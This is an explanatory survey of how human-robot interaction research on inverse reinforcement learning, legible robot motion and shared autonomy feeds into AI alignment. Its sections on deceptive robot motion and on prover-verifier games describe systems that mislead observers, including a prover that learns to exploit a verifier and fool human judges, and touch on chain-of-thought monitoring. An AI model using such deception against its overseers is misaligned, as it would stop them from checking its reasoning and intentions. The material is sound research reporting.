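# Human-robot interaction research as a source of preference-learning and reward-inference ideas in AI alignment

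## How a robot can infer what a person wants

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how robots and people work together, communicate and share control. Most of its problems are practical, such as how a robot arm should hand someone a cup or how much a powered wheelchair should correct an unsteady joystick. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, even when they have stated it badly. Both fields share the technical problem of getting a machine to work out what a person wants, because people rarely describe it completely and correctly.

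Between about 2008 and 2017, researchers in HRI and robot learning developed ways to infer a person's goals from motion, joystick input, pushes, ratings and comparisons. Alignment researchers now work with methods closely related to several of these, including the one that AI companies use to train chatbots on human judgements. The methods rely on a few ideas, mostly from decision theory and machine learning rather than robotics.

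### A robot, a person and a table

A robot arm and a person are clearing a table that still has a mug, a plate and a wine glass on it. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where the objects are, where the person's hand is and how the arm's joints are bent. An *action* is something the robot or the person can do at one moment, such as moving a gripper two centimetres to the left. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. One trajectory takes the gripper straight across the wine glass to the plate, and another goes round the glass. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each available action a probability.

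To say which trajectory is better, a designer first chooses *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory. Here they might be the number of objects put away, the length of the path in metres, and whether the arm passes over the glass. A *reward function* combines them into a score, most simply as a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + w_3\phi_3(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory, each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is its weight. Take weights of 5 for an object put away, −1 per metre and −3 for passing over the glass. A direct path of 0.6 metres then scores 5 − 0.6 − 3 = 1.4, and a detour of 1.1 metres scores 3.9, so the robot should take the detour. If the designer sets the glass penalty at −0.2 instead, the direct path scores 4.2 and wins. Nothing about the table has changed. The preference sits entirely in the weights.

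A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Most versions also include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible in an MDP.

All of this assumes that someone can write down the reward function. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but a good merge also requires keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting off the car behind. Each of these needs its own term, and the designer then has to balance the terms, often by trial and error.

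### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The idea goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page abstract by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. By Arora and Doshi's account, Russell had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. He also pointed out that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. A policy for clearing a dinner table is in effect a list of moves for that table. If the wine glass is moved, some of those moves become wrong, but a reward function that favours putting things away and keeping clear of the glass still applies.

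*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) turned the idea into three algorithms. Two are for the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and the third is for the more realistic case where it has seen only a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell proposed that a machine could use inverse reinforcement learning to acquire a skill from an expert, or a scientist could use it to find out what reward a natural system optimises. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of the scientific use.

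They also found that many reward functions can explain the same expert's policy, which has been the central difficulty in the subject since. A reward function explains the policy if, in every state, the expert's action leads to at least as much expected total reward as any alternative. This gives one inequality for each state and each alternative action. A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies them all, because every action ties for best. Multiplying any valid reward function by a positive number also produces another valid one.

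Other cases are harder to dismiss as technicalities than those two. Suppose the person at the table reaches for the mug. She may care more about mugs than plates, she may take whatever is nearest, or she may be avoiding the glass beside the plate. All three explanations fit, and watching her do the same thing fifty more times will not show which is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's abstract with the observation that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that, for agents whose choices keep some randomness, observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. At the table, this means moving the mug to the far end and seeing whether she still reaches for it.

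Ng and Russell broke the tie among the reward functions that fit by choosing one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This makes the problem a linear programme that can be solved efficiently, but the rule is a convention, and a person's real preferences need not be the ones that maximise this margin.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward function will be used. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A wrong reward function can therefore be good enough for copying someone in the setting where she gave the demonstrations. The guarantee does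 not carry over to a new setting, where reward functions that led to the same behavior in the old one may lead to different behavior. This is a problem because Russell saw easier transfer to new settings as one advantage of a reward function over a policy.

Another response is to infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) did this by combining prior knowledge with the expert's actions. A robot that keeps such a distribution can treat both "likes mugs" and "takes the nearest thing" as possible until it observes something that distinguishes them. This general approach is called *reward uncertainty*.

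### People who are mostly right

If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, one clumsy reach is enough to rule out the reward function that the person actually has. Most of the work since 2007 therefore assumes something softer: people choose better options exponentially more often, but not always. This is the *noisily rational* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality after the distribution in physics that has the same form:

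$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp(\beta R(\xi'))}$$

The denominator sums over all the trajectories the person could have chosen, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random. When $\beta$ is 1, a trajectory worth one unit of reward more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and when $\beta$ is 3, it is about 20 times as likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the model approaches perfect optimality.

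The formula is older than robot learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces models of this family to psychology and economics and describes the Boltzmann version as the most widely used today. The Boltzmann version can be derived by assuming that each option has a true value to the person, that she perceives this value with random error, and that she picks the option that looks best. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, her choice probabilities follow the exponential rule exactly. With only two options, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952.

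Doubling every reward and halving the coefficient $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot show whether someone cares little about the outcome or cares a lot and makes many mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating $\beta$ requires a separate calibration task with a known reward. People also make systematic errors, which random noise does not describe.

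### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did more than any other paper to establish the exponential model in IRL. It studied taxi driving, with the aim of predicting and recommending routes. The method starts from a condition taken from Abbeel and Ng, that the paths the learned model predicts should have the same features, on average, as the paths people took. If real drivers average four miles of motorway and three left turns, the predicted paths should too.

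Many probability distributions over paths meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the condition allows and so adds no preference that the data do not support. The resulting distribution is the exponential formula above, with $\beta$ absorbed into the feature weights. To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the feature totals in the data with the totals that the current weights predict, and moves each weight in the direction that shrinks the gap. When the outcomes of actions are certain, as they are on a road map, the search cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best. For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues needed an approximation.

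Earlier probabilistic models assigned probabilities action by action, which can make equally good routes unequally likely. In a small example from the paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that splits probability evenly at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, which is correct if drivers have no reason to prefer one.

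The researchers used GPS to follow 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. The 22 features were counts such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips.

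Given a trip's start and end, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for 78.8% of the distance on average. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave an overlap of 72.4%. The best rival learning method reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning drivers' preferences, and only about one percentage point came from this particular way of learning them (a difference reported as statistically significant). The test shows that the learned weights predict routes well, but not whether they are the drivers' actual reasons.

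### One update, with numbers

Ziebart and colleagues also used the model in reverse, to guess a driver's destination from part of a trip. The same reasoning works for guessing what a person is reaching for as their hand crosses a table, and most goal inference in HRI works this way.

Suppose a person will pick up either a mug or a plate, and the robot does not know which. Based on past dinners, the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the mug and 0.7 to the plate. Her hand starts 50 cm from each. Let the reward be minus the distance her hand travels, in units of 10 cm, and let $\beta$ be 1. For simplicity, assume that her hand covers the remaining distance in a straight line.

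Her hand moves 20 cm and is now 32 cm from the mug and 42 cm from the plate. If the mug is her goal, her whole path will come to 5.2 units where 5 would have done, a waste of 0.2. If the plate is her goal the path will come to 6.2 units, a waste of 1.2. The model makes wasteful paths exponentially less likely, so the movement gets a score of exp(−0.2) = 0.82 under the mug hypothesis and exp(−1.2) = 0.30 under the plate hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each score by the starting probability and rescales:

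$$P(\text{mug}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.82}{0.3 \times 0.82 + 0.7 \times 0.30} \approx 0.54$$

The mug has gone from underdog to slight favourite. After another 10 cm in the same direction, the hand is 24 cm from the mug and 41 cm from the plate, and the same calculation gives 0.70. How fast the robot changes its mind depends heavily on how rational it takes her to be:

| Assumed $\beta$ | P(mug) at the start | After 20 cm | After 30 cm |
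|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If a robot assumes too high a $\beta$, it will be nearly certain what she wants after a movement that was weak evidence. It will still be undecided when her hand closes on the handle if the $\beta$ it assumes is too low.

### When the goal is a hidden part of the state

Once the robot has assigned the mug a probability of 0.54, it still has to decide what to do. The standard framework for that decision is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see all of the state. At the table, the robot can see the positions of the objects, the arm and the hand, but not the person's goal. It therefore keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible goal, and updates it after every observation as above. Its policy assigns actions to beliefs.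 Suppose that fetching the right object has a reward of 10 and fetching the wrong one has a reward of −10. Acting at once on a belief of 0.54 is worth about 0.8 on average. Pausing until the person's hand reveals her goal, with a penalty of 1 for the delay, is worth 9. Waiting, watching or asking can therefore be the best action in a POMDP simply because of what the robot will learn from it, without a separate rule for curiosity. POMDPs are hard to compute because the policy has to cover every belief the robot might hold, and exact solutions are feasible only for small problems.

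### The question

These methods don't depend on a worry about powerful AI. Ziebart and colleagues suggested that their taxi model could also help warn drivers about traffic, save fuel in hybrid cars and warm up a house before its owner gets home. Eight years later, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a formal definition of the alignment problem and treated the taxi paper's assumption about people as a special case within it. They also showed that the problem they had defined reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

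Human-robot interaction research had practical aims, but it may have produced results that alignment later needed. If so, one possible lesson is that people can do useful alignment work without setting out to, which would matter to anyone deciding which research to fund. A more modest reading is that the same few researchers had both purposes in mind all along. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do mention both in their introduction, where the long-term future of humanity appears alongside self-driving cars, personal assistants and human-robot interaction.

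Three kinds of evidence can help decide between these readings: what the papers cite, who funded them, and what their authors said they were for. Citations are the easiest to check, but authors cite some work because they built on it and other work out of courtesy, and only the surrounding text shows which. Acknowledgements name the funder but don't explain why the researcher chose the problem. Statements of purpose are the most direct evidence, but they need the most careful reading because authors write them partly for reviewers.

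## Robot motion that shows the robot's goal

A robot can infer what a person is reaching for by watching her hand move, and a person working beside a robot needs to infer its goal in the same way. If she can tell early that the robot's arm is heading for a mug, she can take a plate instead. Otherwise she has to wait or risk a collision. In the early 2010s Anca Dragan, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and her supervisor Siddhartha Srinivasa worked out how to plan an arm's motion so that a person watching can tell early what it is reaching for.

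*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of robot motion. *Predictable* motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Legible* motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot's intentions will be clear if it moves as people expect, but the paper argues that this confuses the two properties. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to the quick handwriting people use in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use when someone else has to read it.

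Predictability and legibility conflict when the scene is ambiguous. If the mug and the plate are at opposite ends of the table, a straight reach for the mug is both predictable and legible. If they are side by side, the first half of that reach looks almost the same as the first half of a straight reach for the plate. An arm that swings wide, on the side of the mug away from the plate, makes the goal clear early, but an observer who knew the goal would not expect that route.

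### What the observer infers

To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of what the observer will conclude from the part of the path she has seen. Suppose the robot started at $S$ and has reached $Q$ along the partial path $\xi_{S\to Q}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability she assigns to a goal $G$ is

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $P(G)$ is the probability she gave the goal $G$ before seeing the robot move. The other factor is the probability that a robot heading for $G$ would begin this way. Dragan and Srinivasa treat it as the share of all paths from $S$ to $G$, weighted by their probabilities, that begin with the part she has seen. The weights come from the noisily rational model, with a cost $C$ in place of a reward. The cost represents whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as distance.

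Adding up every possible path is impractical for most robots. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore replace each total with a constant times the term for the cheapest path, an approximation known as Laplace's method. Let $V_G(Q)$ be the *cost-to-go*, the least cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$. The result is

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

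where $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The numerator contains the cost so far plus the cheapest way to finish, and the denominator contains the cheapest way to make the whole trip. A goal is probable if going there by way of $Q$ wastes little.

For an example, let the cost be path length, with a start at (0, 0) and two goals at (1, 4) and (−1, 4) that the observer thinks equally likely. The robot is going to (1, 4). Both goals are the same distance from the start, so only the remaining distances matter:

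| Point reached | Distance to (1, 4) | Distance to (−1, 4) | Probability of (1, 4) | Length of whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1) | 3.09 | 3.25 | 0.54 | 4.12 |
| (1, 1) | 3.00 | 3.61 | 0.65 | 4.41 |
| (5, 1) | 5.00 | 6.71 | 0.85 | 10.10 |

The first point is a quarter of the way along the direct path, where the observer can still do little better than guess the goal. Going to (1, 1) first makes the trip 7% longer and raises the probability the observer assigns to the true goal to 0.65. Going to (5, 1) first raises it further but makes the trip more than twice as long as the direct path.

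### The legibility score and its limit

A score for a whole path averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the duration $T$, with more weight on the early moments:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^*\mid\xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int (T-t)\,dt}$$

The weight $T-t$ shrinks to zero because a correct guess is worth little once the gripper is nearly on the mug.

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) gave a method for finding paths with a high legibility score. The planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly bends it slightly to raise the score. The resulting paths lean away from the other goal, and lean more when the goals are close together. Animators have long exaggerated movement for the same purpose, but the planner does so without being explicitly programmed to. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one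 is straight, because leaning either way would suggest a neighbour. The planner may also move the arm closer to an obstacle than people would expect, to rule out the other goal.

In some scenes the search would keep bending the path forever, because the cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot is heading for. That cost cancels when $Z$ rescales the probabilities, so wasted movement doesn't make any goal less likely. In the table's example the probability can never pass 0.88, because the two remaining distances can differ by at most 2. Dragan and Srinivasa instead used a cost based on squared speed, and showed that with this cost and two goals, the score keeps rising as the path becomes more extreme.

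A real observer would start to wonder whether the robot had broken down or was going somewhere else altogether. The model includes neither possibility. Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to let the planner maximise legibility only among paths whose total cost stays under a ceiling:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{legibility}(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C[\xi]\le\beta$$

Dragan and Srinivasa call the permitted set a *trust region* because they trust the model only inside it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the rationality coefficient with the same symbol. The ceiling keeps the robot away from paths where the model is badly wrong but, as they acknowledge, does not repair the model. Someone still has to find the right ceiling by testing paths on people.

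### Tests on people

In the first study of their 2014 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people's judgements agree with the formulas. They recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them slowed-down videos of a reach for one of two objects close together. The figure reaching was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that the eyes would not reveal the goal. Each figure had one path with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score.

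To measure legibility, they asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored higher the earlier they came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. The advantage was weaker for the human figure. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity lowers their confidence.

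A separate group drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average, again a small effect. The prediction failed for HERB, whose legible path people found at least as close to their expectations as its predictable one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's big hand would knock over the other object, another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. This is a serious problem for the method, because all the formulas depend on knowing what the observer expects the robot to minimise, and for a complicated robot there may be no single answer.

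The second study used only the dot and varied the ceiling $\beta$. Of 320 recruits, 297 gave usable answers. Each saw either the most predictable path or one of six that the planner had produced with ceilings of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The ceiling accounted for about 20% of the variation in legibility, a much larger effect than in the first study. Scores rose until $\beta$ reached 40 and then stopped rising. Dragan and Srinivasa had also predicted that scores would fall when the ceiling was high enough, but found no significant fall.

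The pattern of answers suggested an explanation. With a very high ceiling, people either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, so the score could not register what they made of the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of the predictable path, the path for 40 or the path for 320. They named the goal, rated their confidence and rated how far they believed that the robot was heading for neither object. Success and confidence were highest at 40, and people who saw the path for 320 believed much more strongly that the robot wanted neither object. (Two of the paper's printed p-values, 0.28 for the human figure's predictability and 0.45 for confidence in the follow-up, contradict the text's claims of significance and are probably misprints.)

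The follow-up supports the trust region, but Dragan and Srinivasa designed it after their main measure failed to show the decline they expected, and they tested only a dot with two possible goals. The figure of 40 has no meaning outside that set-up.

Watching videos of a robot is also very different from working with one. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan had people share a physical task with the robot. Legible motion made the teamwork more efficient and fluent than predictable motion did. Predictable motion in turn did better, by a larger margin, than motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions.

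### Deceptive motion

A planner that can raise the probability an observer assigns to the true goal can do the same for a false one. Dragan's thesis generalises the legibility method to deception, pointing gestures and help with remote control. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) summarises three deceptive strategies from *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014). An *exaggerating* path is a legible path towards a decoy. A *switching* path aims at a goal picked at random at each step, and an *ambiguous* path keeps all the goals equally probable.

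In the two-goal example, the robot is again heading for (1, 4). If it exaggerates by going first to (−1, 1), the observer gives the decoy a probability of 0.65, the same as the true goal gets in the legible case. If the robot goes straight up the middle, both goals stay at 0.5 until it turns.

*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) reports that exaggeration deceives people more than ambiguity does. In its user study, set in an environment with obstacles, two later planners deceived people significantly more than the gradient method that Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had used. That method bends a path a little at a time, so it can miss a better route on the other side of an obstacle. People may also learn to recognise a trick they have seen before. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) tested variants in which the robot doubles back to the other target at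 the last moment, and varying the paths helped the deception keep working over repeated encounters. In simulations in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), the decoy itself moves, and an exaggerating robot tracks it before turning to the real goal.

### Legible planning in 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods assume that the observer sees the whole path and that all observers have the same relationship to the robot, friendly or hostile. Yammanuru and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their planner looks for a path that is legible to friendly observers and illegible to hostile ones when each sees only part of the scene. In one test, a single friendly observer could see one patch of the floor. The path most legible in full view scored 0.333 because it curved out of that patch, while a straight line scored 0.440 and the planner's path scored 0.452. With one friendly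 and one hostile observer watching partly overlapping areas, the planner raised the friendly observer's score from 0.438 to 0.540 and kept the robot out of the hostile observer's sight. When one observer's area lay entirely inside the other's, the planner's path scored worse for the friendly observer than a straight line did.

These scores come from the same observer model that Dragan and Srinivasa used, and no people took part. The paths also became more extreme as the optimisation ran longer, so the problem that led to the trust region remains.

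Other researchers study when legibility helps real people. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies robots that pass people in hallways and still weights early movements more heavily. As the title indicates, the benefit depends on whether the person is distracted. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how a robot's motion affects the corrections people give it, and cites earlier findings that legible motion improves trust and comfort and draws more informative feedback. If those findings hold, the way a robot moves partly determines the quality of the corrections it learns from.

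Other methods control how legible the motion is instead of producing a single most legible path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) both use diffusion models, which generate a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies the idea to plans rather than arm movements. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot has no goal of its own because it is helping a person reach hers, so its motion has to show which goal it has inferred and how certain the inference is.

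### "Legible" reasoning in language models

Alignment researchers now apply the word "legibility" to written reasoning. Many language models work through a problem in text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can check this text for signs of misbehaviour as long as they can read it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, cite the 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa only in a sentence about what "legibility" means in other fields. These OpenAI researchers use the word to mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and they took their method from earlier work on prover-verifier games. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems. In its helpful role it earns reward for being correct and convincing, and in its deceptive role for being wrong and convincing. A smaller model,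 the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As the models trained, people working under time limits became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind grade a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a human can follow it. They cite no research on robot motion. A text can get full marks for legibility under their rubric even if it reveals nothing about the model's final answer, whereas for Dragan, motion that revealed nothing about the robot's goal would not be legible. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want AI developers to publish a legibility score for each new model. They cite an article on reasoning transparency that Dragan wrote with Rohin Shah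 of Google DeepMind, but none of her papers on legible motion.

The two literatures therefore share the word "legible" and a researcher, but the work on legible reasoning does not build on the mathematics of legible motion. (The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dragan co-wrote, does cite the motion research.) Both have run into a similar difficulty. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it came to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and they ended each round once fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct. A motion planner with no trust region similarly exploits the gaps in its observer model. Dragan and Srinivasa restricted the planner, whereas Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it. This made the verifier harder to fool, but they did not find enough evidence that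 it made the solutions easier for people to judge.

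## Shared control when the person's goal is uncertain

Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick usually has fewer controls than the arm has ways to move. To pick up a bottle, she has to position the robot's hand, turn it to the right angle and close it, but a joystick moves the hand in only two directions at a time. Switching between controls and correcting small errors makes simple tasks slow and some tasks impossible. In *shared autonomy*, the person's input and the robot's own planning together determine what the arm does. In an early example from 1963, the engineer Raymond Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise.

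When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the robot can finish the grasp for her if it is clear which object she wants. But if a bottle, a cup and a box are all on the table, the only evidence of her goal may be that she pushed the joystick forward. Many systems therefore predict the most likely goal first and then help her reach it.

### Blending the person's command with a prediction

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that one formula covers many earlier kinds of assistance:

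$$\text{next position} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,P$$

$U$ is where the person's input would take the arm next, and $P$ is where the robot predicts the arm should go. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the robot takes over. If the person's input would move the arm 2 cm left and the robot's plan would move it 2 cm forward, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the arm moves 1 cm left and 1 cm forward. Dragan and Srinivasa call this way of combining the two *policy blending*.

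To find $P$, the robot predicts which object she wants and then how she would like the arm to get there. The simplest guess is the nearest object. A better guess also uses the path so far. The formula for this is the same one Dragan and Srinivasa later used to plan legible motion, except that here the robot is the observer.

They proposed that $\alpha$ should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. In their experiment they measured confidence by distance:

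$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the predicted goal and $D$ is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose that $D$ is 20 cm, that $\alpha$ equals $c$ and that the arm starts 50 cm from the nearest object. The person then gets no help at all for the first 30 cm. When 10 cm remain, the robot contributes half of the movement. Using the probability of the predicted goal as the confidence measure doesn't remove the problem. If there are ten equally likely objects on the table, that probability is 0.1, and the person does nine-tenths of the work until her movements single one out. In a cluttered scene this may not happen until the hand is almost there.

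The robot could instead take over when it is less sure, but then it will sometimes move the arm to the wrong object. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this trade-off with eight students, who moved the robot's arm by moving their own in front of a motion tracker. Each trial had two objects, and the student had to grasp the farther one. A *timid* mode gave the robot more control as its confidence rose, but never full control. An *aggressive* mode took over once the robot's confidence passed a threshold. In half the trials the researchers gave the robot the right goal, and in the other half it wrongly predicted the nearer object until the student's input came closer to the farther one.

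A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds to a task, and the average task took about 28 seconds. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall, but the experiment made the robot predict wrongly half the time. When the task was hard and the prediction right, the aggressive mode was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that having the robot take over aggressively would be faster overall if it was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, though this figure is rough because the study had eight students.

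The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. But on easy tasks with a correct prediction, some preferred the timid mode even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without noticing that they had lost control, and found that the robot matched their intentions very well. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the right amount of help depends on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and who the user is.

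### Helping before the goal is clear

If the bottle and the cup are both in front of the arm, moving forward helps whichever one the person wants. A robot that has to choose a goal before it helps cannot take advantage of this. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot choose its movement by considering all the possible goals together. (A system by the roboticist Kris Hauser had already planned for a whole distribution over goals, but for efficiency it assumed a particular cost, squared distance.)

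They described the problem as a POMDP in which the person's goal is hidden and her joystick inputs are the evidence about it. They assumed she steers towards her goal in a noisily rational way, without accounting for the robot's help.

The robot first updates its belief. If $u_k$ is the person's input at step $k$ and $x_k$ is the arm's position then, the probability of a goal $g$ after $t$ steps is

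$$p(g\mid u_1,\ldots,u_t)\ \propto\ p(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(u_k\mid x_k,g)$$

Here $\pi(u_k\mid x_k,g)$ is the probability that a person who wants $g$ would give input $u_k$ from position $x_k$. The formula uses only her inputs as evidence, not the arm's movements, because the robot causes some of those movements. If the robot moved the arm towards the cup and then treated that movement as evidence that she wanted the cup, it would become more and more certain of its own guess.

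Then it chooses a movement. For each goal, the robot calculates the cost-to-go of each movement, which here includes the cost of the movement itself. It averages these costs over its belief $b$:

$$Q(b,a,u)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

where $a$ is the robot's movement, $u$ the person's current input and $Q_g$ the cost-to-go if the goal is $g$. The best movement has the lowest average. In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested, the cost also included the squared difference between the robot's movement and the one the joystick commanded, so the robot paid a price for departing from her input.

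Suppose there is an object ahead on the left and another ahead on the right, and the robot can move forward, left or right. The costs-to-go are in the second and third columns:

| Movement | Cost if she wants the left object | Cost if she wants the right object | Average at belief 0.5 and 0.5 | Average at belief 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Left | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
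| Right | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 9.4 |

At first the robot considers both objects equally likely to be the one the person wants, so it moves forward. That is the best movement given its uncertainty, though it wouldn't be the best if the robot knew which object she wanted. Then she pushes the joystick left. If someone who wants the left object would do that with probability 0.8, and someone who wants the right one with probability 0.2, the robot's belief that she wants the left object rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In this example the robot turns left once that belief passes two-thirds, so it now turns.

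When the arm is directly between the two objects, no movement helps with both, so the robot's help grows with its confidence and the method behaves much like policy blending. The two methods differ most when the objects lie in roughly the same direction, as they usually do at the start of a reach.

Averaging the costs is also different from picking a goal at random in proportion to its probability and pursuing only that one. In the table's example, a robot that picked this way would go left half the time and right half the time, at an average cost of 8.5. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares these two rules for an assistant that infers a person's goal from both her actions and spoken or written instructions. It also notes that the rules differ in safety, because the most efficient plan for the most likely goal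 sometimes makes another likely goal unreachable, for instance by using up something both need. An assistant that averages the costs takes that loss into account and keeps both goals within reach, whereas one that commits to a single goal ignores it.

### Why the robot never asks

Solving the POMDP exactly is impractical here, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called *QMDP* or *hindsight optimization*. Each $Q_g$ is the cost of finishing the task when the goal is known, so averaging them amounts to assuming that the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next movement.

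Under this assumption, the robot places no value on gathering information. Suppose the robot in the example could also ask the person which object she wants, at a cost of 0.5, or stand still for a moment, at a cost of 0.4. If it knew the goal, the rest of the task would cost 7, so asking does bring the expected total down to 7.5. But QMDP assumes the robot will also know the goal after standing still, and gives that option a total of 7.4. The robot therefore stands still, and if the person does nothing in the meantime, its belief doesn't change and it makes the same choice again.

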